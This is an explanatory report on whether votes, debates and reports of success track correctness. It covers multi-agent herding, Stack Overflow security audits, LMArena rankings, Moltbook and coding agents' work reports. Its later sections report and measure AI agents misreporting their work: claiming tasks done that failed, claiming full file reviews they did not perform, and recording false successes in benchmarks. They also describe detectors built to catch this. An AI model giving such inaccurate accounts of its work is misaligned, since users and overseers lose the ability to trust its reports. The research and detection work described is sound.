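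*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), the largest study of such exchanges, also found that debate helps on questions with correct answers. It followed more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages about maths problems and political statements. Discussion made the groups more accurate at maths, and the agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On the political statements, which had no correct answer, opinions often drifted to the political right. Correct agents may have had more influence in maths because other agents can check a maths argument for themselves.

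### Groups that start out wrong

A debate does most harm when agents give up correct answers. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Yibo Hu (2026) argues that it is hard to build a filter that blocks harmful changes and allows helpful ones, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Recognising harmful changes would therefore require already knowing which first answers were right.

In the experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many other agents had chosen a different answer, and answered again. It saw no arguments, so the test measured social pressure alone. One model correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing that three other agents had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

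Signals such as a model's stated confidence predicted whether its first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. This was also roughly the limit for telling harmful changes of answer from helpful ones. A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. The models' written reasons for changing were no better than chance at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.46. Yibo Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity to make them trust their own answers more or less, which changed how often they revised, but harmful and helpful changes rose and fell together.

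The next experiments let whole groups of agents revise their answers. The outcome depended heavily on how many started out right.

| Question set | Final answer right when most started right | Final answer right when most started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71–100% | 0–32% |
| ARC (school science) | 94–100% | 0–36% |

Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups of different models were right on 60–66% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 71–77% for their best member. When a minority had the correct answer, the rest of the group outvoted it at least 71% of the time, although this figure comes from only 5 to 21 questions per test.

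A vote before the discussion would also have been wrong on most of these questions, so the collapse is a weaker argument for voting than it may seem. But an initial split may give a user reason to check the answer, and the discussion replaces it with unanimity. Wei's AI reviewers lost some of their disagreement in the same way. Groups tended to end up right if more than about 36% to 39% of their agents started right. That turning point is below one half, probably because the wrong answers were often divided among several options.

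Yibo Hu concludes that designers should add information before agents revise their answers instead of filtering the changes afterwards, because a test result or a retrieved document can show the model something new, while a filter can use only what it already knows. The paper's own evidence for this is limited. Agents abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when the other agents were unanimously wrong as when they were divided, so it helps to avoid showing an agent several copies of the same mistake. Stronger evidence comes from the earlier experiments that gave medical models counter-evidence and coding agents a failure message.

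Yoa's team limits how often agents consult one another. One agent answers alone and asks others, one at a time, only when it is unsure. This costs about 1.3 times as much as using a single agent. Their proof that this method improves accuracy assumes that consulting others does no harm on average when none of them has the right answer. Yibo Hu's results cast doubt on that assumption.

### When no agent has all the facts

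Voting can't replace discussion if each agent knows something different. For example, one agent may have seen an error message while another knows which version of the software is running, and neither can find the fault alone. Anthropic tested this kind of problem in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). According to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, most groups had trouble combining what their members knew. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information.

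Making the agents more sceptical also made them reject correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate. Yibo Hu found the same problem when adjusting how much models trusted themselves, because a general level of trust applies to good and bad advice alike.

Communication was more clearly useful for dividing up work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share what they found on a forum, while a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The group also produced about four times as much output and searched a much larger area. Within the same area, the two methods cost about the same per flaw but found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found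 that agents that learned skills from one another had no overall advantage over independent agents that used the same number of tokens.

### Herding when agents see a score

Agents on a public service may see a count of earlier votes without any discussion, and they can still converge on a choice. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment in which agents saw a stream of other agents' simple choices and came to agree, even though no choice was correct or earned a reward. Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) reports that follow-up studies suggest the same tendency can make models accept incorrect answers. Yibo Hu cites a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues in which a wrong consensus overturned correct answers more readily than a correct consensus corrected wrong ones.

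Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured how much a visible count can mislead agents. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate groups chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In most groups, people could see how often earlier members had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, including some that few people chose when they couldn't see the counts.

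In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw these counts, and eight of those groups also saw the list sorted by popularity.

Visible counts changed the results for every model. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's distribution of recommendations moved from the distribution agents produced independently. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when agents saw only the counts, and four times as large when the list was also sorted. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent popularity did.

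People also recovered from bad starts more reliably than AI agents did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones. Among the AI groups with sorted lists, the average change was close to zero.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics, and the people could sample as many songs as they liked. The comparison between models is more reliable. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability herded less, and GPT-5's shift was close to that of people when the lists were sorted. Today's leading models are more capable than any of the 13 models, so they may herd even less.

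No song is objectively the right choice, so the experiment shows that agents departed from their independent choices, not that they made mistakes. The herding arose because agents could recommend only the songs they had opened, and they chose which ones to open after seeing the scores. Letting them open twelve songs instead of four reduced the herding but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, if an early vote pushes a good technical answer down a search page, agents may never open it and so never vote for it. An agent that can test technical answers has better evidence than lyrics provide, but only about the answers it opens.

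### When to overrule a majority

A final check could still recover a correct answer that was outvoted in a debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examines debates on six question sets, where the vote split two to one on 39.1% of questions. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always siding with it would probably lower accuracy, but a perfect rule for choosing when to do so would raise accuracy by ten points.

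The proposed method trains a small classifier to recognise when the majority is wrong. The classifier uses 22 measurements of how the debate developed, how the agents voted and how good their arguments were. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the arguments.

The classifier replaced a wrong majority answer with a correct one 39 times and did the reverse 9 times, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It recovered only about a fifth of the correct minority answers. An AI judge given the same task lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

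This modest success is compatible with Yibo Hu's argument. An imperfect signal can't separate all the good changes from the bad ones, but it can identify a few cases where the majority is very likely to be wrong. Unlike the debating agents, the classifier also has another model's assessment of their arguments and was trained on examples of which past majorities were wrong.

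## Records of public votes on answers and chatbots

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and usually knew the answers. On public sites, people vote on whatever they happen to read, and there is no answer key. To find out whether such votes track correctness, auditors have to judge a sample of answers by a standard independent of the votes, then compare the results with the votes.

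### Secure answers and popular answers

Security is a hard subject for such an audit because insecure code usually runs without any visible fault. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected Java security code from Stack Overflow answers and kept only code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form. They labelled it by hand, using a list of known weaknesses such as broken ciphers and encryption keys written into the program. Of the 1,429 answers that contained this code, 644 (45%) were insecure.

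The person who asks a question on Stack Overflow can mark one answer as accepted. In this sample, 239 of the 536 accepted answers (also 45%) were insecure, so acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure.

The average scores (upvotes minus downvotes) were actually higher for insecure answers.

| Topic | Share of answers that were secure | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure |
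|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | 30% | 7 | 18 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 54% | 5 | 7 |
| Encryption with a pair of keys | 94% | 5 | 8 |
| Hashing (digital fingerprints) | 71% | 5 | 14 |
| Random numbers | 52% | 1 | 21 |
| All | 55% | 5 | 14 |

These averages make the votes look worse than they were. When Chen and colleagues compared the answers by rank, which stops a few extreme scores from dominating, they found no overall difference between secure and insecure answers. A small number of very popular insecure answers must have raised the average. A typical insecure answer scored about as well as a typical secure one, so a reader still couldn't use the score to choose between them.

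An answer's topic predicted whether it was secure better than its votes did. Someone who assumed that all the answers about secure connections, and no others, were insecure would have been right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for someone who assumed that every answer was secure.

Chen's team also concludes that reputation, the points that users earn mainly from upvotes, doesn't help identify secure answers. Across all the answers, it barely did, since a randomly chosen secure answer came from a more reputable author than a randomly chosen insecure one only about 54% of the time. But very high reputation was some evidence of security. The site's "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure, compared with 47% of everyone else's.

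The largest group of insecure answers shows why people vote for such code. When a program opens a secure connection, it checks a certificate that proves the server's identity and stops with an error if the check fails. The code in these 32 answers made the program trust every certificate, which removed the error along with the protection against an attacker who impersonates the server. Askers accepted 13 of the answers. Only one answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment that mentioned the problem.

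Posting similar code is a kind of agreement, and it was no more reliable than the votes. Groups of similar insecure code had 3.8 copies on average, compared with 3.0 for secure code. Many of the copies weren't independent opinions, because 109 users had pasted the same code under several questions. In 46 of 103 sampled cases, the pasted code didn't directly answer the question.

Some of the voters judged better than the audit suggests. Four of the insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used an old version of the TLS security protocol. According to Chen's team, researchers didn't find that version to be broken until 2011 or 2012. An upvote for one of them in 2009 may have been reasonable, but it still counts towards the answer's score today.

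### An earlier audit with a different result

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, found that insecure answers had slightly lower scores than secure ones. They studied Android code and compared scores only for code they also found in Google Play apps.

| | Fischer, secure | Fischer, insecure | Chen, secure | Chen, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5 | 14 |
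| Average views | 4,341 | 8,117 | about 18,700 | about 36,500 |
| Score per 1,000 views | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In both samples, the insecure answers had about twice as many views as the secure ones, and so more potential voters. Dividing by views roughly corrects for this. The correction removes about half of the gap in Chen's sample, where insecure answers still did somewhat better, and widens the gap in Fischer's, where they did clearly worse.

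The samples differ in ways that could explain this. Fischer's comparison included only answers whose code had reached an app. Chen's sample was broader, but it included only answers whose code appeared more than once on Stack Overflow. Chen's team, which also included Felix Fischer, described the earlier sample as too narrow to represent the site. The two teams also labelled some code differently. Fischer's counted the ageing SHA-1 hash function as secure because it wasn't easy to exploit, while Chen's counted it as insecure.

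Neither study compares answers to the same question, which is the comparison a reader has to make. If a popular question has an insecure answer with 40 votes and a secure one with 60, the secure answer correctly ranks higher, but the other answer's 40 votes still raise the average for insecure answers.

Fischer and colleagues also report that insecure answers averaged 15.5 points when the comments included a security warning and 6.2 when they didn't. These figures can't describe the same answers as the 4.4 above, because an overall average must fall between the averages of its two parts. It is still plausible that answers with warnings scored higher, since popular answers attract more comments of every kind. The warnings didn't keep people from copying the code. The insecure code found in the most apps, 180,388 of the 1.3 million examined, had warnings in its comments.

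### Answers that go out of date

A technical answer can also become wrong after people have voted for it. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched comments for words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that commenters seemed to have called obsolete. They checked 669 of these by hand and confirmed about 75%.

For 58.4% of the answers, the comment pointing out the problem appeared within 24 hours of the answer, and in one case within two minutes, so the advice was probably already obsolete when its author posted it. This percentage can't be applied to all obsolete answers, because new answers get more attention from people who know the subject. An answer that slowly becomes outdated may never receive a comment, and the study would miss it.

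Authors and other users rarely fixed obsolete answers. In a sample of 669 confirmed cases, they updated 20.5% of the answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. When they did respond, they took 118 days on average. Of all the answers flagged as obsolete, 44.1% were accepted answers, and the researchers found no case in which the asker accepted a different answer after the comment.

Zhang's team also ran a check that didn't depend on comments. Internet standards are published in numbered documents called RFCs, and an official list records which ones have been replaced by newer documents. On Stack Overflow, 21,591 answers mentioned an RFC, and half of them (10,793) cited one that has since been replaced. Users had updated only 611 of these, or 5.7%. Even in the most affected topic, readers had flagged just 0.36% of answers as obsolete. The 50% and 0.36% figures don't measure the same thing,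 because some answers that cite an old standard are still correct, but the large gap between them suggests that comments reveal only a small part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers they examined still worked for people with older software. Readers can't identify these answers from their vote scores, because a score doesn't record which version each voter was using. Stack Overflow has since added an optional sort order that gives recent votes more weight, which should help when enough people are still voting.

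That may no longer be true of many topics. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow users asked 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014. The article doesn't give the number of votes, and people can still read and vote on old answers. But if voting has fallen anywhere near as much, most scores now reflect what programmers thought years ago.

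### How an answer collects votes

Stack Overflow normally shows the highest-scoring answers first, so an answer that gets a few early votes also gets more readers. Suppose 1,000 people open a question with two equally good answers. Everyone reads the first, 30% go on to read the second, and 1% of each answer's readers upvote it. The first answer gets ten votes and the second gets three. Even if the second answer were better and its readers were twice as likely to upvote it, it would get only six. The worse answer would still score higher, even if every reader voted honestly and independently rather than copying earlier votes, as happens in an information cascade.

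The reputation system encourages people to answer quickly. An upvote earns an answer's author ten points, so someone who posts first can collect points before a more careful answer arrives. Users need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, so a newcomer who copies an answer and finds a fault in it may be unable to lower its score.

Only the asker can accept an answer, and the asker couldn't solve the problem alone. Until 2021, Stack Overflow also placed the accepted answer at the top whatever its score. Researchers often treat acceptance as a sign of quality. For example, Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019), in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, assume that the accepted answer is the best one when they build models to predict acceptance from features such as an answer's length and code. Chen's results show that this assumption fails for security.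 An asker can probably judge whether an answer makes an error message go away better than whether it is secure.

The records don't include voters' reasons. They also don't show which answers a visitor read, because Stack Overflow counts views of the whole page. An answer may have no votes because a hundred people read it and weren't convinced, or because nobody scrolled down to it. An auditor can't tell these cases apart from the records, and the answers that nobody saw could include some of the best.

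In an experiment by Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, 91 people rated answers on a simulated version of Stack Overflow. The experiment varied each answer's position, its score and whether its code contained comments, which are notes that explain the code without affecting what it does. Participants rated answers with commented code as more helpful, while position and score made no significant difference.

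This suggests that people who read an answer judge it partly by its presentation and aren't much swayed by its rank. Rank still matters in the example above because it determines what people read. Real users may also rely on the score when they have to choose quickly. Figl and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which developers often picked code by its score and acceptance mark without considering its security.

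### Readers who miss the errors

When chatbots began to answer programming questions, presentation became an even less reliable clue to correctness. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. When they asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, the programmers preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, often because they were thorough and well written. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

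The 52% figure describes a model from 2023 and is now only of historical interest. The ten recent models that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed 95% of single coding requests on average. The rate at which readers miss errors may have changed less, because it depends on people as well as models. It could even have risen if the remaining errors are subtler. But the estimate of that rate comes from 12 people judging an old model's errors, so it is too uncertain to apply directly to current models.

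### Votes that rank chatbots

LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena, collects votes on chatbots on a much larger scale. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote.

The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a single rating. The ratings predict how often one chatbot will beat another:

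chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, A should win 64% of the time. The site chooses the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, so it can compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each lead is about 70 points. A is then about 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time. This works only if the same qualities determine the votes for every pair of models.

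The ratings measure which answers people prefer, which may not be the correct ones. Suppose model X answers 90% of questions correctly and model Y answers 80%, and their errors are independent. X alone is right on 18% of questions and Y alone on 8%. Suppose voters notice the difference in 60% of these cases and choose the correct answer. In all other cases they vote on style, and 55% prefer Y's. Y then wins 51.2% of the votes and ranks above X, although it makes twice as many errors. If voters always noticed when only one model was right, X would win with 51.3%.

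Correctness therefore has less influence on the ranking when models are nearly always right or when voters can't spot mistakes. Both conditions are more likely now than when the site opened, at least for everyday questions.

Researchers can partly separate the effect of style on votes from the effect of an answer's other qualities. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, added differences in answer length and formatting to the statistical model used to rate chatbots. If long answers tend to win whichever chatbot writes them, the adjustment attributes those wins to length and lowers the ratings of wordy chatbots. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tested. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

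Even after the adjustment, the ranking doesn't measure accuracy. The adjustment covers only the features that someone has counted, so a confident or flattering tone can still win votes. It may also remove credit that a model deserves, since some answers are longer because they include a necessary step.

Companies that advertise their ranking also have a reason to optimise for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 identical versions each received a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This advantage fades only after the launch, as the published model collects new votes.

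Testing many versions can also help a company find the style that voters like. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it. The two differed mainly in their tuning, so voters were probably rewarding the conversational style more than any difference in knowledge.

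Singh's team also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, far more than most developers. In one experiment, training a model on such data more than doubled its win rate on a test built from similar requests. LMArena replied that submitting more models for testing isn't unfair to developers who submit fewer. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about access, but developers who can pick the best of many results still have a statistical advantage.

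### A network where agents vote

All of these voters were people, but on the social network Moltbook, AI agents post, comment and vote. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first weeks, between 27 January and 9 March 2026.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
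| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Upvotes in total | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes in total | 19,340 | 1,084 |

On Moltbook, agents' downvotes on posts amounted to only 0.6% of their upvotes. On Reddit, the human site whose design Moltbook copied, downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes. With so few downvotes on Moltbook, readers couldn't identify a bad post by its score.

The likely reason is that agents on Moltbook download a file of instructions every 30 minutes and work through its checklist, which included commenting but not upvoting. The agents could also read general advice to "upvote good posts", but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that they ignored it until it became an explicit step. The number of votes on such a site may therefore depend more on how somebody wrote the checklist than on what the agents thought of the posts. Adding a voting step would produce more votes,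 but the agents may not examine the posts any more carefully.

Zerhoudi's team also concludes that votes carried no information about quality, because a post's length had a correlation of only 0.063 with its upvotes. This is weaker evidence, since length is a poor measure of quality. Length was also more closely related to engagement than that correlation suggests. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer received any comment or upvote, compared with 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words. Length seems to have affected whether agents responded to a post, but not how many upvotes it received once they did. The study didn't check whether any of the posts were correct.

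Moltbook also gives each agent a reputation score called karma, and two research teams disagree about what it means. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers. They call karma a "robust indicator" of trust between agents and say agents prefer to follow others with a record of reliability. Zerhoudi's team found a correlation of 0.001 between the same two measures and regards karma as meaningless.

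The samples probably account for much of the difference. Ting and colleagues planned to collect 10,000 posts, but the site's download limits left them with 3,050, which may have come disproportionately from established agents. Zerhoudi's data cover more than 100,000 agents, including a few with extremely high karma, and a few such outliers can hide a relationship that holds for the rest. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four posts can account for at most about 31,000 points.

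Even if the higher correlation is right, it doesn't support the claim about trust. Agents that Moltbook displays prominently would gain both karma and followers, whether or not their posts were reliable. Testing the claim would require checking what high-karma and low-karma agents wrote, which neither team did. Moltbook is also a place for general conversation, so its agents had less need for accuracy than agents looking for a bug fix.

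### Early voting at Stack Overflow for Agents

A technical exchange such as Stack Overflow for Agents, which combines votes with reports of use, should be a better test, but its early records are small. On 13 June 2026, three days after the launch, its front page listed 172 agents, 144 posts and 61 votes. Three days later, it listed 275 agents, 242 posts and 191 votes.

Voting was therefore growing faster than posting, but there was still less than one vote per post. Even if every vote had gone to a different post, at least 51 of the 242 posts would have had none. The real number was almost certainly higher, because votes usually concentrate on a few popular posts. With so few votes, a post's score is very weak evidence of what other agents think of it, and even weaker evidence of whether it is correct.

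These numbers are now out of date. According to EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026), people later created agents on the service up to ten times as fast, helped by a plugin for ChatGPT. More agents should mean more votes per post, unless they mainly write posts of their own.

Stack Overflow for Agents has at least one rule that makes its votes more independent. According to its guidance, an agent's reputation improves when *other users'* agents find its posts helpful, and activity between a user's own agents doesn't count. This should stop someone with several agents from using them to raise one another's reputation, but agents with different owners may still run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

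Nobody has published an audit of whether the platform's highly rated posts are more accurate than the others. Stack Overflow gave no accuracy figures when it launched the service. The notes to PHP Architect's December interview about it list trust as a topic but give no accuracy figures either. At the start, the platform had 242 posts, which one person could have tested in a few weeks.

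## Audits of reports that an answer worked

A report that an answer worked should be better evidence than a vote, because whoever files it has tried the answer. Suppose readers upvote 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while people who run the answers report success for 95% of correct ones and 25% of wrong ones. If an answer initially has a 50% chance of being correct, one upvote raises that chance to 55%, while one report of success raises it to 79%.

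In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on the outcome learned to ignore unhelpful hints, and their reliance on the hints fell from 29% to 4%. Participants who received no feedback showed no such decline. Explanations are a poor substitute for this feedback because they can make people accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers as correct when an AI explained them, although only half the answers were right. Explanations that argued only for the answer misled people most.

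An honest report can still mislead if the fix has a defect that its users can't see. A fix may also work with one version of a library and fail with the next, or run well for an hour and crash after three days. And a user who gives up on a fix may not report anything.

### Who reports and who stays silent

Suppose 100 agents try a fix and it works for 60 of them. Half of those 60 report that it worked, but only a tenth of the other 40 report that it failed.

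| Result | Agents | Share that report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix worked | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Fix failed | 40 | 10% | 4 |

The published success rate is 30 out of 34, or 88%, although the true rate is 60%. The published odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rate for successes to the reporting rate for failures. Here that is 1.5 × 5, or 7.5 to 1. With 10,000 agents, the published rate would still be 88%, but it would look more trustworthy because it was based on more reports.

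This can also rank a worse fix above a better one. If a second fix works for 80 agents in 100, and 30% of its users report back regardless of the result, its published rate is 80%, which ranks it below the first. The bias can also lower a fix's published rate. If annoyed users of the first fix report half of the failures and satisfied users report a tenth of the successes, its published rate falls to 23%.

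The platform could show how many agents never reported a result by publishing how many tried the fix. If 100 agents tried it, and 30 reported success, 4 reported failure and 66 reported nothing, the true success rate must be between 30% and 96%, provided the reports are accurate. That range is too wide to be much use, but it describes the evidence more fairly than "88%", the success rate among only the 34 agents that reported.

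Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, measured this kind of bias in 51,062 rare coin auctions on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other. About 99% of the ratings that buyers left were positive, but they estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. They inferred this from how often the buyer, the seller, both or neither left a rating, and from who rated first. If all the ratings were honest, their figures imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers left one, compared with about 3% of dissatisfied buyers. Some buyers probably feared that the seller would retaliate. Agents have less reason to fear that, but an agent that abandons a fix may try another and never return to the post.

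Users of AI products rarely give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of a coding assistant's replies. *UXBench* (2026) counts only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. People sometimes repeat a request for other reasons, but many of these users were probably unhappy with the answer and didn't click anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs ratings from Anthropic's Claude, also warns that they may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

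### What coding agents report about their own work

If every agent filed a report, the bias from silence would disappear, but the reports could still be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked what agents told developers at the end of real programming work. They randomly sampled sessions from a public collection of conversations, chose one report from each, and removed unsuitable reports, leaving 435. One researcher compared the reports with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's actions, and another verified the result.

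The team counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The share of work that was wrong may differ, because an unsupported claim can be true and a report can misdescribe work that succeeded. Most individual claims were sound, and the team's later test of a detector implies that about one in five was unfaithful.

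In one case, a developer was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that this ensured they would exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every database command, because it skipped any block of text that began with a comment, and every block did. The agent had changed the code but had not checked that the tables existed.

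To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate sample of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 of these claims.

| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10 |
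| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy because of a check on the previous one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one type. They also cover only problems that users noticed. Users can easily see a wrong count in a list but may never challenge a false explanation, so the true mix of problems could be different.

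On average, dealing with one of these problems took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the averages. The time doesn't include the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

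Yang's team also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports before anyone relies on them. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record of the work, and gives its verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the team gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
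|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The detector's instructions drew on the common types of unfaithful claim, which may have helped it find them. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its real performance could be lower than measured.

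Other experiments show that agents overstate their work even when nothing prevents them from doing it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

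Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a platform should give "did not work" more weight than "worked as written".

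### Claims of success that the system contradicts

A record of an agent's actions may not show whether the task succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used tests in which a program checks the system's final state, such as whether a refund is in the database. Advani calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but fails this check.

The first set of tests, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. Advani's main percentages are shares of the *failed* runs, but a customer would also see successful ones. The last column below is an estimate of how often a claim of success was false, assuming that agents claimed success whenever they succeeded.

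| Setting | All runs | Failed runs | Failed runs with a false claim of success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tests, agents claimed success after almost half of their failures. Nearly nine in ten of their success claims were still true, because the agents usually succeeded.

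In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could check the system independently, for example by seeing whether a phone worked again. This may have exposed failures before the agent could declare success. This explanation is plausible, but Advani had only one setting of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

The second set, AppWorld, asks agents to do jobs in everyday apps, such as sending a payment. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%, the agent recorded "success" at the end. The figure is high partly because Advani included only runs in which the agent recorded either success or failure, and left out 3,120 that stopped without recording anything. Counting those as failures without a false claim would lower the share to 28.5%. The tau2-bench figures, by contrast, include runs with unclear closing messages among the failures.

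The AppWorld results also came from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, while the models in tau2-bench included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even within tau2-bench, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share also varied by type of task. In AppWorld, false claims made up 94.5% of the classified failures in tasks with the music app Spotify but 65.2% in Amazon tasks, which often require a concrete action such as placing an order.

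False successes would further distort the example of the 100 agents. Suppose 20 of the 40 agents that failed think they succeeded, and half of those 20 report success, just as half of the successful agents do. The platform then receives 40 reports of success and two of failure, and publishes a success rate of 95% for a fix that works 60% of the time.

Advani also tested whether AI judges could spot false successes by reading the record of a run. Five judges were tried with several prompts on tau2-bench, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't solve the problem. They tended to trust confident closing messages and to mark down agents that admitted failure. On AppWorld, where there were no closing messages to read, the best AUROC was 0.54.

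Simple classifiers trained on word patterns in runs with known outcomes reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. However, half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks.

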